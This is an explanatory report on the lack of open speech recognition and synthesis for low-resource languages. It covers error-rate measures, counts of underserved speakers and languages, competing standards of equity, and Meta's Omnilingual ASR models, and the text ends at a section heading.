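# Digital language equity and the lack of open voice technology for unsupported languages

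## What makes a language unsupported by voice technology?

Voice technology is software that lets people use phones, computers and other devices by speaking and listening instead of typing and reading. Its two main components are automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, and speech synthesis, or text-to-speech (TTS), which turns text into spoken audio. English, Mandarin, Spanish and French have accurate software because they have thousands of hours of recorded speech. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little or no such data, according to *2.2 Data imbalance & low-resource languages*, part of a guide by CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on access to information across languages. People who speak only one of those languages cannot use voice technology to ask about a sick child, a failing crop or a late welfare payment.

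A language is unsupported when a given product offers no speech recognition or synthesis in it, or none good enough for a caller to finish a task. The same language can therefore be supported on one phone line and unsupported on another. A low-resource language, by contrast, is one with little recorded, transcribed or written digital data for training software, however many people speak it. "Digital language equity" broadly refers to the goal of correcting the lack of support, though people can mean quite different things by it.

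### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

A farmer in western Kenya might ring an advice line and ask, in Dholuo, why her maize leaves are turning yellow. In most new services of this kind, speech recognition software transcribes her question. A large language model, trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, then produces a reply, and speech synthesis software reads it aloud. The language model answers the question as transcribed, so a mistake in the transcript carries through to the spoken reply. Older phone lines often work without most of this software. Interactive voice response (IVR) plays recorded or synthetic speech, takes key presses or spoken answers, and works without internet access.

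Each of these programs needs its own kind of data. Speech recognition learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and CLEAR Global's *5.5 TTS versus ASR-oriented recording* calls for recordings that vary in accent, speed, age, gender and region. When the Mozilla Foundation started Common Voice, its project for collecting speech from volunteers, industry guidance put the requirement at around 5,000 hours for a product such as a voice assistant. Developers now need less because they usually start from a model already trained on other languages. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, trained a Dholuo recogniser this way on 207 hours. Transcribing that much speech is still slow. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) reports that ten native speakers of Bambara in Mali spent an average of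 30 hours correcting a machine's draft transcript for each hour of speech.

The language model needs a great deal of written Dholuo. It may also cost more to run in a language its makers did not plan for. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and their software splits some languages into many more tokens than English. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues report in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford University white paper, that speakers of Bengali, Amharic or Santali pay at least six times as much as English speakers for the same task.

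For synthesis, CLEAR Global reverses its advice for recognition and recommends a neutral tone, standard pronunciation, normal speed and no background noise. Hoarse, fast speech recorded beside a road is useful for training a recogniser but not a synthetic voice, so a project that wants both usually has to record twice. Google Research's *WAXAL*, a speech collection for 27 African languages, holds about 1,846 hours of natural speech for recognition and a separate 565 hours of high-fidelity recordings for synthesis. Synthesis can work with less, and Pava and colleagues cite systems that need only five minutes of audio in a new language.

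### Word error rate and character error rate

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure of speech recognition. It compares the software's transcript with a human one, called the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. If the two texts can be lined up in several ways, the count uses the one with the fewest errors. The rate can go above 100% because added words count as errors.

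One of Gatere's Dholuo excerpts reads "tijni nigi ber mogundho ahinya", which the software transcribed as "tijni nigi ber mogwundho ahinya". One word of five is wrong, so S = 1, D = 0, I = 0, N = 5, and the word error rate is 20%. Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The reference has 30 characters, counting spaces, and the software added one "w", so the CER is about 3%.

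Another excerpt from the same system shows how widely the two measures can differ. The reference reads "gitero e chiro ka giuso" and the software wrote "gitero e chiro ka gi uso". Every letter is right, but the formula counts "giuso" as replaced by "gi" and "uso" as an added word. One extra space therefore causes two errors in five words, a word error rate of 40%. Over the full Dholuo test, Gatere measured a word error rate of 34% and a character error rate of 9.6%.

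Whether word error rate or character error rate is fairer depends on the language. One Tatar word can express what takes seven words in English, and Thai and Japanese put no spaces between words, which is why *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) uses only character error rate. But character error rate can make a system look better than it is, because one wrong letter may change the name of one crop into another or force a user to retype the whole word.

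Both measures count only one spelling of a word as correct, but many languages allow several. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a machine's output in 22 Indian languages while leaving any legitimate spelling alone. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones by an average of 20.4 points of word error rate. The team traced the inflated error rates to variant spellings, a few human slips, and audio that could fairly be heard in more than one way. They then listed the permitted spellings of each word, had native speakers check the lists, and rescored the same machine transcripts. On Tamil, the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, fell from 44.4% to 21.5%. It had trailed a model the team tuned for Indian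 languages by 17.4 points, and the gap shrank to 4.3. A high word error rate in a language without settled spelling is therefore weak evidence of bad software until someone has checked what the errors are.

### Four conditions behind one word

**The language is missing from the menu.** The software either refuses a caller's speech or treats it as another language. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, list Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole as languages whose speakers may face this, and note that word error rate cannot measure this failure because there is no transcript to score. The problem tends to last because most systems fix their list of languages at release, and adding one later requires experts to retrain the system, which few communities can arrange (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Omnilingual ASR*).

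**The language is listed as supported, but the service is unusable.** Published accuracy figures may be correct but still misleading. *Vimarsha* (2026) tested recognisers for Indian languages on ordinary benchmark audio and then on recordings made "in the wild", using a measure that allows for legitimate spelling variants. The best systems' error rates rose from roughly 10–15% to 27–34%, and the rate for AWS Transcribe, Amazon's commercial service, rose from 12.2% to 36.8%. Support for a language may also exclude some of its varieties. Cunningham and colleagues mention voice interfaces that support Parisian French but not Senegalese French. Some developers hold a language back because the service would be unusable. Gatere's recogniser for Kalenjin, another Kenyan language, was left out of the live service because its error rate was still about 69%.

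**The language works only in a closed product.** People can use the software on its owner's terms, but nobody else can download it, inspect it or build on it. CLEAR Global places languages such as Swahili, Tamil and Czech in a middle group that may have some commercial support but still lack speech data. Small developers' products can be closed too. Gatere's Dholuo recogniser runs online behind a login, and its trained model was private when the paper came out. A user with a good connection can use the recogniser, but a clinic that wants to run a Dholuo helpline on its own machine cannot.

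**The language lacks a keyboard, a font or an agreed spelling.** This is the most fundamental problem and the main subject of the Stanford white paper. Pava and colleagues argue that before a language can exist in digital text, its script needs a place in Unicode, the international standard that assigns a code to every character. Without one, devices cannot store or send the script. The language also needs legible fonts, a workable keyboard, and entries in a shared repository of local formats for dates, numbers and plurals, which software makers use to translate their menus. Newly invented and revived scripts need all of this too, and some communities write in scripts that are newer than the software.

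The white paper calls languages without such support "digitally disadvantaged" and counts over 6,000 of them. On a scale it adapts from *Ethnologue*, a reference catalogue of languages, 3,996 languages show no sign of digital support, and only 128 have reached the levels that include any speech processing. The scale evidently measures a language's digital tools rather than its number of speakers, since Latin is on the top level with English and Chinese, while Hokkien, with tens of millions of speakers, is two levels down.

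Digital disadvantage and scarce data often occur together, but a language can have one without the other. Mongolian has sizeable collections of text but incomplete support for its script. Welsh has modest collections but good tools, because a government paid for them. More often, each problem makes the other worse, as the Kenyan work shows. Kikuyu spelling uses the letters ĩ and ũ, but the transcripts that Gatere started from contained wrong characters, such as "å" in place of "ũ". The project corrected these errors where native speakers or other evidence could settle the intended letter. Otherwise it discarded the whole recording, which reduced the amount of speech data.

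Some languages have no written form, and their speakers may not want one. Ordinary speech recognition outputs text, so it cannot serve these speakers. For this reason, Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system. The usual chain of recogniser, language model and synthetic voice does not work for unwritten languages, but researchers are working on systems that go directly from speech to speech or from speech to images.

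These conditions call for different remedies. More varied recordings may help a language that is listed as supported but whose voice tools are unusable. They don't help when the only good recogniser is proprietary, which calls for a licence or a competing recogniser. A language without a standard keyboard may need years of committee work before anyone can transcribe a recording.

### What "open" can mean

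A speech model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. In the loosest and most common sense, a model is open if anyone may download its parameters and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" for such models because most developers who publish parameters withhold the training data and training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more in version 1.0 of its definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the full code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private if the developer cannot share them, an exception that matters for recordings of people's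 voices.

In *FAMA*, Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2025) describe where well-known speech models fall along this range. OpenAI's Whisper has open parameters, but its training data and training code are not open. Meta's SeamlessM4T can be downloaded, but its licence forbids commercial use. OWSM, which imitates Whisper's training using public data, publishes its parameters and code, though some of its data lack an open licence. The paper's own model, FAMA, covers English and Italian and has open parameters, data and code. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) warns that restrictions on some Swiss German recordings may invalidate the open licences of models trained on them.

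For a small developer, most of the practical benefits of openness come from downloadable parameters. The developer pays no fee for each call, although computing still costs money, and Gatere had to rent some of NVIDIA's most powerful processors. The developer can also adapt the model. NVIDIA published a multilingual recogniser, the developer Tony Kipkemboi adapted it to Kenyan Swahili and published the result, and Gatere adapted that version to Dholuo and Kikuyu using a separate collection of Kenyan speech. If the model is small enough, it can also run without a connection, and Keren and colleagues released one with 300 million parameters for low-power devices. Open data and code matter more to someone who wants to train a model from the beginning or check whether the test recordings were in the training set.

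Speakers who rely on a company's technology also depend on its decisions. Urdu readers prefer a flowing script called nastaʿlīq, but Apple's devices displayed Urdu in the simpler naskh style until an open letter went viral in 2014 and helped persuade the company to change, as Pava and colleagues recount. Closed speech products leave their users similarly dependent, since the owner can remove a language as easily as add one. With an open model, users can keep running their copy whatever its developer decides.

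### Three standards of equity

Equity could mean that voice technology works equally well in every language. It could mean that the technology works well enough for essential tasks in every language, even if it works better in some. Or it could mean giving priority to the worst served, so that every improvement counts, but counts more when it goes to people who have less. Political philosophers call these views egalitarianism, sufficientarianism and prioritarianism, and have long debated them in relation to income and health.

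Suppose a Kenyan agency can pay for one of two projects. The starting error rates are close to Gatere's, at 34% for Dholuo, 43% for Kikuyu and 69% for Kalenjin. The rest is invented. Project A would cut the error rate for Dholuo to 20%, and Project B would cut the rate for Kalenjin to 57%. Callers can get reliable farming advice once the rate is below 25%.

| Standard | Effect of each project | Ranking |
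|---|---|---|
| Equal performance | The gap between best and worst is 35 points now, 49 after A and 23 after B | B, then neither, then A |
| Enough for essential tasks | No language is below 25% now, one is after A, none after B | A first; B and neither tie |
| Priority for the worst served | A gains 14 points for the best served, B gains 12 for the worst served | B, then A, then neither |

The three standards rank the options differently, and each has an awkward consequence. Under equal performance, the agency should do nothing rather than give Dholuo speakers a working service. Under sufficiency, Kalenjin speakers can be left waiting indefinitely, because no step the agency can afford would bring them up to the threshold. Under priority for the worst served, the money goes to a Kalenjin recogniser that still gets more than half the words wrong, which no farmer can use yet. Defenders of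 that choice would reply that a 57% error rate is a stage on the way to 25%, but that is true only if someone funds the next stage.

The result for equal performance also depends on whom the agency compares. If it compares the languages with English instead of with each other, Project A narrows a gap and doing nothing ranks last. Equal performance also requires error rates that mean the same thing in each language, and Gatere warns that these do not, because the three sets of recordings differ in speakers, topics and spelling. Sufficiency avoids the comparison, but someone must establish how many errors a caller can tolerate for each task. A language missing from the menu would not appear in the agency's figures, although its speakers have less than anyone in the example.

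## How many languages and people lack voice technology?

No one seems to have published a careful count of the people who lack voice technology in any language they speak well. CLEAR Global puts the number at "almost 4 billion", and a joint commitment by AI companies, governments and charities in September 2026 puts it at 3.4 billion. Neither figure comes with a calculation, and the two count different things. Counts of languages are better documented, but they range from 33 to about 1,600 depending on how good the technology has to be.

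### The 4 billion and the 3.4 billion

The larger figure, 4 billion, goes back at least to CLEAR Global's fundraising leaflet *4 Billion Conversations* (2021), which used it for the half of the world that machine translation, speech recognition and conversational AI, taken together, had not reached. Symons (2021) also put the people who "do not speak the languages of power" at around half the world's population. That source is a CLEAR Global presentation, *Leaving no one behind, whatever their language*. The world then had just under 8 billion people, so the 4 billion may simply be half the population, rounded.

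Later sources use nearly the same number but define it differently. CLEAR Global's *4 billion conversations*, the campaign's web page, states that over 4 billion people cannot get information or communicate digitally because little or nothing exists in their languages. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) states that "up to four billion" people face "digital or language exclusion". Only CLEAR Global's *Speech Resource Finder*, an online search tool, applies the figure to speech technology alone, stating that almost 4 billion people speak languages with little or no support. Because the figure has stayed nearly the same across four definitions, it probably was not calculated from any of them.

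The figure of 3.4 billion appears in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). It refers to speakers of languages "currently underrepresented in today's AI models", and the goal is for them to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. That covers AI in general, typed as well as spoken. The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls the number an estimate but doesn't explain it or define "underrepresented". The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that 600 million people have gained a voice service since 2021.

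*A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, from the Center for Global Development, gives a third figure that, like the others, fits its description only loosely. It says AI works well in English, French, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, which "leaves 4 billion people" whose native languages and local conditions AI represents poorly. But on the usual estimates those five languages have only about two and a half billion native speakers, which would leave well over 5 billion people. Subtracting second-language speakers as well brings the remainder down to roughly 4 billion. The list of five is presumably only illustrative, but the sentence doesn't make clear whether to subtract second-language speakers, and doing so changes the result by more than a billion people.

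Other estimates are much lower. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six levels by how much digital data each has. Seven languages made the top level, "the Winners". The bottom level, the "Left-Behinds", had 2,191 languages with about 1.2 billion speakers in total. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article for the United Nations Development Programme, also mentions extending AI's benefits to over 1.2 billion more people, a figure that may come from the 2020 paper. A *Manila Bulletin* column, *language is the missing link in the ai revolution* (2025), gives nearly a billion speakers for the roughly 3,200 languages that *Ethnologue* calls "emerging" in their digital support.

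Perhaps a billion people speak languages with almost no technological support, and another three or four billion speak languages with inadequate support. An "emerging" language has some digital content or a way to encode its script, but no speech tools. Unless the languages below that level have far more speakers than anyone supposes, most of CLEAR Global's 4 billion must speak languages with at least a spell-checker or machine translation, and some of those languages also have speech recognition. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as "little" support, which CLEAR Global does not define.

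### What second languages do to the count

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, every voice service works in only one language, which is the first language of 40 million. Of the other 60 million, 35 million have learned some of it, but only 15 million of them know it well enough to describe a child's symptoms over the phone. If only first-language speakers count as having voice technology, 60 million people lack it. That number falls to 25 million if anyone who knows some of the language counts, and is 45 million if people must know it well enough to use a health line.

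A health ministry needs the last of these numbers but will rarely have the data for it. According to CLEAR Global, information on which languages people use is lacking for half the world's population. *Language and Digital Humanitarian Action* (Kemp, 2024), a study for CLEAR Global and the mobile industry body GSMA, found that aid organisations often overestimate how many people can use a second language confidently. They can't correct this from their own records, because people who cannot use a service don't appear in its user data. Ability also varies by task. Someone may be able to check a mobile money balance in a second language but struggle to use a medical chatbot.

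The errors can be large. CLEAR Global's *Why the data behind voice technology matters* cites government figures showing that only 20% of women in parts of Mozambique understand Portuguese, the official language. In eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 10 million people speak Nande, while officials communicate mostly in French and Congolese Swahili. A count based on first languages would class all Nande speakers as unserved. A count that included second languages would class those who know Swahili as served, but a speech recogniser trained on the Swahili of coastal Kenya may not recognise theirs.

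That last problem also affects people left out of a first-language count, such as Portuguese speakers in Angola and English speakers in Nigeria. Accounting for second languages would lower the total and including speakers of poorly served varieties would raise it, but nobody has measured either effect worldwide.

### From 33 languages to 1,600

The languages that lack voice technology are easier to count than the people who lack it, provided everyone agrees on what a language must have. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes the five levels *Ethnologue* uses to grade digital support, which are "still", "emerging", "ascending", "vital" and "thriving". A "still" language shows no sign of support, while an "ascending" one has spell-checking, translated software or machine translation. Some speech processing first appears at "vital", and virtual assistants at "thriving".

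Simons and colleagues, who developed this scale, made the strictest count. They checked 143 digital tools and found full support in 33 languages, or 0.4%, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025). CLEAR Global estimated in its 2024 brief that around 50 languages had technology good enough for general communication. The Stanford white paper reported at least some speech processing for 128 languages. Meta claims the most, with speech recognition for 1,600 languages, a figure the next section examines.

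Comparing such counts over time is risky. The drop from 3,996 "still" languages in the white paper to about 3,200 in the Manila column is not necessarily progress, because *Ethnologue*'s publisher checks a new and longer list of tools for each edition. A language can move up because the publisher added an existing tool to its list. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark that uses the scale, warns that levels in different editions are not directly comparable.

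Commercial products cover far fewer languages than the research models do, and people often repeat claims about their coverage without checking. Imam, Belay and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*, without citing a source, that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant "recognize no African languages". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Apple, Amazon and Google have all released their assistants in Arabic, the main language of North Africa. The claim is closer to the truth for these three assistants in languages south of the Sahara, but it does not hold for speech recognition in general, since Google added Swahili and Amharic to its voice typing in 2017.

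For anyone setting up a phone line, the difference between a voice assistant and a cloud speech service matters. An assistant is a finished product for the owner of a phone or speaker, while a cloud speech service is a component that developers rent, usually with a longer list of languages. CLEAR Global's finder automatically reads the lists published by four cloud providers (Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon and ElevenLabs), so a developer can look up whether any of them offers speech recognition or synthesis in Hausa, for example. A listing does not guarantee that the product works on real calls.

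### How unevenly developers spread their work

The most detailed recent survey, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), counts AI models and datasets rather than people. It covers 6,003 languages, each with at least one documented word and a known location. The counts come from archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, from every December between 2020 and 2025. They include speech recognition and synthesis but do not separate these from text.

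They summarise the result with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and approaches 1 if a single language has them all. The team found 0.910, the same score as if 9% of languages shared all the models equally and the other 91% had none. Many models claim to support dozens or hundreds of languages, which might make the spread look more even than it is. When the team counted only single-language models and datasets, the coefficient rose to 0.966.

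When languages are ranked by their number of models, the number falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.89 among the leading languages and 1.69 further down. Doubling the rank therefore leaves a little over half as many models in the first stretch and less than a third as many in the second. The change comes near rank 116, held by Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Almost all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, publishers and government offices producing text in them. Occhini and colleagues interpret the break as the line between languages with institutional support and languages without it. That is plausible, but the break alone doesn't show that institutions caused it.

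Hugging Face might be a poor guide to what works, since anyone can upload a broken model. As a check, the team searched 7,417 research papers for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. By rank 196, the chance that a language had even one benchmark had fallen below half. Most of the world's languages therefore have no shared test for speech recognisers.

Among the 1,732 languages in the team's regression, the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, both on a logarithmic scale. The slope is 0.312, so a language with ten times the speakers has about twice the models, and it would need about 1,600 times the speakers to have ten times the models. Removing the 20 largest languages barely changes the slope. The regression leaves out languages with no models, because zero has no logarithm. These languages tend to be small, so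 including them would probably make the link between size and support look stronger.

Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million in West and Central Africa. On the slope above, Igbo should have nearly five times as many. Other large languages fall further short. Nigerian Pidgin, with around 85 million speakers, and Wu Chinese, with around 80 million, have ten models each, and Chittagonian, with 13 million speakers, has one. Any of these shortfalls could be random, since about one language in twenty would fall as far below the line as Nigerian Pidgin and Wu do by chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation for the geographic pattern. The large languages with fewer models than expected are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while the small languages with more than expected are overwhelmingly European. These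 include several Saami languages of Finland and some languages with no native speakers, such as Latin and Old English.

However, rich countries do not reliably support their own minority languages. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. Within the United States, the languages without a model are most densely concentrated in California.

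Occhini and colleagues also built EQUATE, an index of how feasible it would be to develop language technology for each of the 6,003 languages. It combines existing data and tools, internet access, and social conditions such as income and education, and two surveys of experts helped to set the weights. Beyond the well-served languages, more than a thousand already have web text, Bible translations, grammars or archives of recordings to build on. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or tools. Moroccan Arabic belongs to a different group, with little digital text but good infrastructure. Developers have preferred standard Arabic because they expect it to be useful to more people. The team states that a high score does not mean a community wants the technology.

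### Speech data alone

Because Occhini and colleagues mix text with speech, their figures may overstate voice support for languages that have translation models but no speech recogniser. Imam and colleagues looked more directly at speech data and found 74 datasets covering 111 African languages, of about 2,000 spoken on the continent. Of the roughly 33,000 hours in these datasets, more than 22,000 are Kinyarwanda recordings from YouTube, a large share of them untranscribed. That leaves about 11,000 hours for all the other languages. A single English dataset, LibriHeavy, has 55,000 transcribed hours.

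Speech data is uneven even among languages considered well supported. *Technological Development Models in the Context of Speech Corpora Imbalance* (Bairamova, Gavrilov et al., 2026) compares established languages and excludes low-resource ones. Its Digital Resource Saturation Index relates the amount of open speech data in a language to how much content its speakers could be expected to produce and consume. English dominates, and many non-Western languages, including Russian, have less open speech data than their communities' size and activity would suggest.

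A language can score low on this index and still have good voice services. For example, a company can train an excellent Russian recogniser on private recordings even though the open collections are small. The shortage of open data affects those who have no other data to start from, such as a university or a small firm.

### Is the gap widening?

Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divides between languages are "widening exponentially". The gap has grown in absolute numbers, since English has gained up to 50,000 new models in a year and the languages at the bottom have gained about four each. The relative gap may not have grown. A language that goes from two models to six has tripled its total, so English would have to triple its own to keep the ratio the same.

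The paper's yearly figures do not show whether concentration has risen. They measure how far the distribution deviates from Zipf's law, under which the second-ranked language has half as many models as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. For models, the deviation rose from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024. But a distribution that follows Zipf's law perfectly is already very unequal, so a larger or smaller deviation can mean either more inequality or less. A Gini coefficient for each December would answer the question, but the paper does not provide one. The 2020 levels from Joshi and colleagues cannot serve as an earlier measurement, because they cover a different set of languages and are based on different evidence.

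Even if concentration has risen, people at the bottom may be no worse off, and may even be better off. The team calls English "overresourced", so another English model adds little to what English speakers can do. For a language with no recogniser, the first one that works could make a voice-operated phone line possible. In the invented example below, every model is a working speech recogniser.

| Language (invented) | Recognisers in year 1 | Recognisers in year 5 |
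|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 900 |
| B | 15 | 90 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Languages with at least one** | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Concentration rises, and A's lead over E grows from 80 recognisers to 899, but speakers of D and E can now use a voice service for the first time. Conversely, if A had stayed at 80 while B rose to 60 and C to 40, the Gini coefficient would have dropped to 0.49, but D and E would still have no recognisers. If the aim is for everyone to have enough for essential tasks, the last row of the table matters far more than the one above it.

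The real data have no such row for speech, because a listing on Hugging Face does not show that a model works. The closest thing in the paper is an estimate of how many speakers had at least one ready-made chatbot in their language between 2020 and 2024. It adds up the speakers of every language that systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini covered. This total rose sharply almost at once, faster than mobile phones or personal computers had spread, and then slowed. Occhini and colleagues take the slowdown as a sign that the remaining languages are being locked out. It could equally mean that the companies had already covered most of the large languages, so each later addition brought in fewer people. The total also includes second-language speakers, so someone who speaks Luo, Swahili and English can count up to three times. And it measures coverage by chatbots, which may handle a language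 in writing but not over the phone.

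## Have open models for more than a thousand languages closed the gap?

Open models have greatly increased the number of languages with a speech recogniser, but many of the new recognisers are not accurate enough for a phone service. Omnilingual ASR, a family of open models Meta released in November 2025, covers 1,600 languages by Meta's count. More than 500 of them had never had a recogniser before. When outside researchers tested the largest models on everyday speech in African and Indian languages, the models got between a third and a half of the words wrong on average. Further training on a single language usually reduces errors greatly, but someone has to record and transcribe speech in that language first.

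### How one model learns many languages

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, covers 99 languages. OpenAI trained it on transcribed audio from the web, which is scarce for most languages. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) reached about 1,100 languages in 2023 by learning first from audio without transcripts. Omnilingual ASR uses the same method with more data and a larger model.

Training begins with recordings alone, a stage called pretraining. The software cuts each recording into slices of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 20 milliseconds, and hides some stretches of them. A neural network called the encoder processes the audio around each gap. It then has to pick the hidden slice from 101 candidates, of which 100 come from other gaps in the same recording. Keren and colleagues give the penalty for each hidden slice as

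loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃)) ]

In this formula, c is the encoder's description of the gap, q is the true slice, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃. The function sim measures how alike two descriptions are. If the model rates all the candidates equally likely, the loss is log 101, or about 4.6, and it falls as the model gives the true slice a higher probability. This training requires neither a transcript nor the name of the language. Meta used 4.3 million hours of audio, including 460,000 hours whose language it had not identified.

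An encoder that does well at this exercise has learned regularities of speech, such as which sounds tend to follow which. In the second stage, fine-tuning, Meta added a component that outputs text and trained the whole system on transcribed speech in about 1,690 languages. The languages with the most audio would have dominated training, so the team made each language's share of the training within a collection proportional to its hours raised to the power 0.25. A language with 10,000 hours has 1,000 times as much audio as one with 10 hours, but under this rule it comes up only about 5.6 times as often. In trials with a smaller model, this rebalancing cut the average character error rate for the languages with the least data from 26.4% to 23.1%, without worsening results for the largest languages.

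The carry-over of learning from one language to another is called transfer. To measure it, Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, fine-tuned 24 open multilingual models on 50 low-resource languages, using only 82 hours of speech in total. The same architectures trained from random values instead of pretrained ones had character error rates at least 60 percentage points higher. Twelve of the 50 languages were not on any model's list of supported languages. Before fine-tuning, every model had an error rate of at least 46% on those twelve. Afterward, the best model's error rate was 11.7%.

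Transfer has limits, though. A model first trained on forty of the languages learned the other ten no faster. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at English, Spanish, French and German, where the median model lost 5.7 points.

### What Meta released

The encoder comes in four sizes, with roughly 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each size is available with either of two decoders, which turn the encoder's output into text.

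The simpler decoder uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It outputs one character or a blank for every slice of audio, and the software then merges repeats and removes the blanks, so that "mm-aa-i-zz-e" becomes "maize". CTC is fast, but it sometimes writes a whole sentence in the wrong script.

The other decoder, LLM-ASR, adds 1.2 billion parameters and writes one character at a time, based on the audio and the text so far. Developers can also specify the language and script, which cut one version's character error rate on Common Voice recordings from 11.8% to 7.9%. LLM-ASR's architecture is based on that of large language models, but it only transcribes speech, so it cannot answer a caller's question.

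For the transcribed speech, Meta combined public collections, licensed and internal recordings, and newly commissioned recordings. The commissioned recordings total 3,350 hours in 348 languages, an average of just under ten hours per language. Paid speakers answered open questions in their own words, such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances. Speakers recruited by a second supplier checked small samples in 206 languages and found recordings filed under the wrong language code in 20 of those languages. Similar errors may remain in the languages nobody checked, but the samples were too small to estimate how many.

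Meta AI's *Model Card for omniASR-LLM-7B* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the model and sell products built on it. The MMS licence forbids commercial use. For a company or social enterprise that charges for its service, the licence may matter more than any difference in accuracy. Meta also published its code and the commissioned recordings, but not its internal audio, so outsiders can adapt the models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

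### Accuracy by hours of training audio

Keren and colleagues at Meta report that their largest LLM-ASR model has a character error rate of 10% or less in 78% of languages (1,237 of 1,570). The 1,570 exclude languages the team could not place in one of 14 linguistic groups. The team also sorted a fuller list of 1,676 languages by how much transcribed audio each had in training.

| Transcribed training audio | Languages | Under 10% character error | Share | Average character error rate |
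|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% | 3.1% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% | under 5% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% | 18.0% |
| **All** | **1,676** | **1,272** | **76%** | |

The table does not establish that ten hours of transcribed speech is enough, because the kind of test audio changes along with the number of hours. For over a thousand languages, the evaluation uses recordings that Meta gathered for MMS, in which a few people read religious texts aloud in good conditions. The model's average character error rate on those recordings is 1.9%. The commissioned languages have spontaneous speech, often with background noise, and since they average under ten hours each, many of them must be in the bottom row. In a separate test on newly added languages, the average was 22.6%. Languages in the bottom row therefore had less training and, in many cases,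 a harder test, and the table cannot separate the two effects. Some of the good scores in the middle row may also be due to an easy test.

Another of the team's experiments suggests how much the easy test matters. They trained a smaller model on the religious readings alone, then tested it in languages it had learned, using FLEURS, a collection of encyclopaedia sentences read aloud. The character error rate was 35.7%, compared with 12.0% for a model trained on all the collections. Although FLEURS is also read speech, its different texts, speakers and recording conditions were enough to triple the errors. Background noise alone did less harm. Error rates were high for the noisiest 1% of recordings, but fell quickly as noise decreased and then stayed fairly level.

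### From wrong letters to wrong words

A voice service needs whole words, and a character error rate of 10% can leave errors in many of them. If each letter had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of getting a five-letter word entirely right would be 0.9⁵, or 0.59. About 41% of five-letter words and 65% of ten-letter words would contain an error.

In practice, a speech recogniser's letter errors tend to cluster in the same words, while the words around them are correct. Suppose a transcript has 100 five-letter words and 50 wrong letters. If the errors were independent, about 41 words would contain at least one. If each misrecognised word had two wrong letters, 25 words would be wrong, and if all five letters were wrong, only 10 would be.

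Speech recognisers with character error rates near 10% get about a third of words wrong. Gatere's Dholuo recogniser got 9.6% of characters and 34% of words wrong. Zolkepli's best character and word error rates across 50 languages were 9.5% and 34.4%. The best fine-tuned model in *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) averaged 9.8% and 31.5% across 19 African languages. Results for individual languages vary widely. The same model had character and word error rates of 10.3% and 25% in Amharic, but 8.4% and 43% in Soga, a language of Uganda. Each Amharic character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so words have few characters that can go wrong.

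A transcript in a language that only just meets Meta's 10% standard could therefore easily have a third of its words wrong. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a word error rate of 20% as a common threshold for practical use.

### Tests on everyday speech

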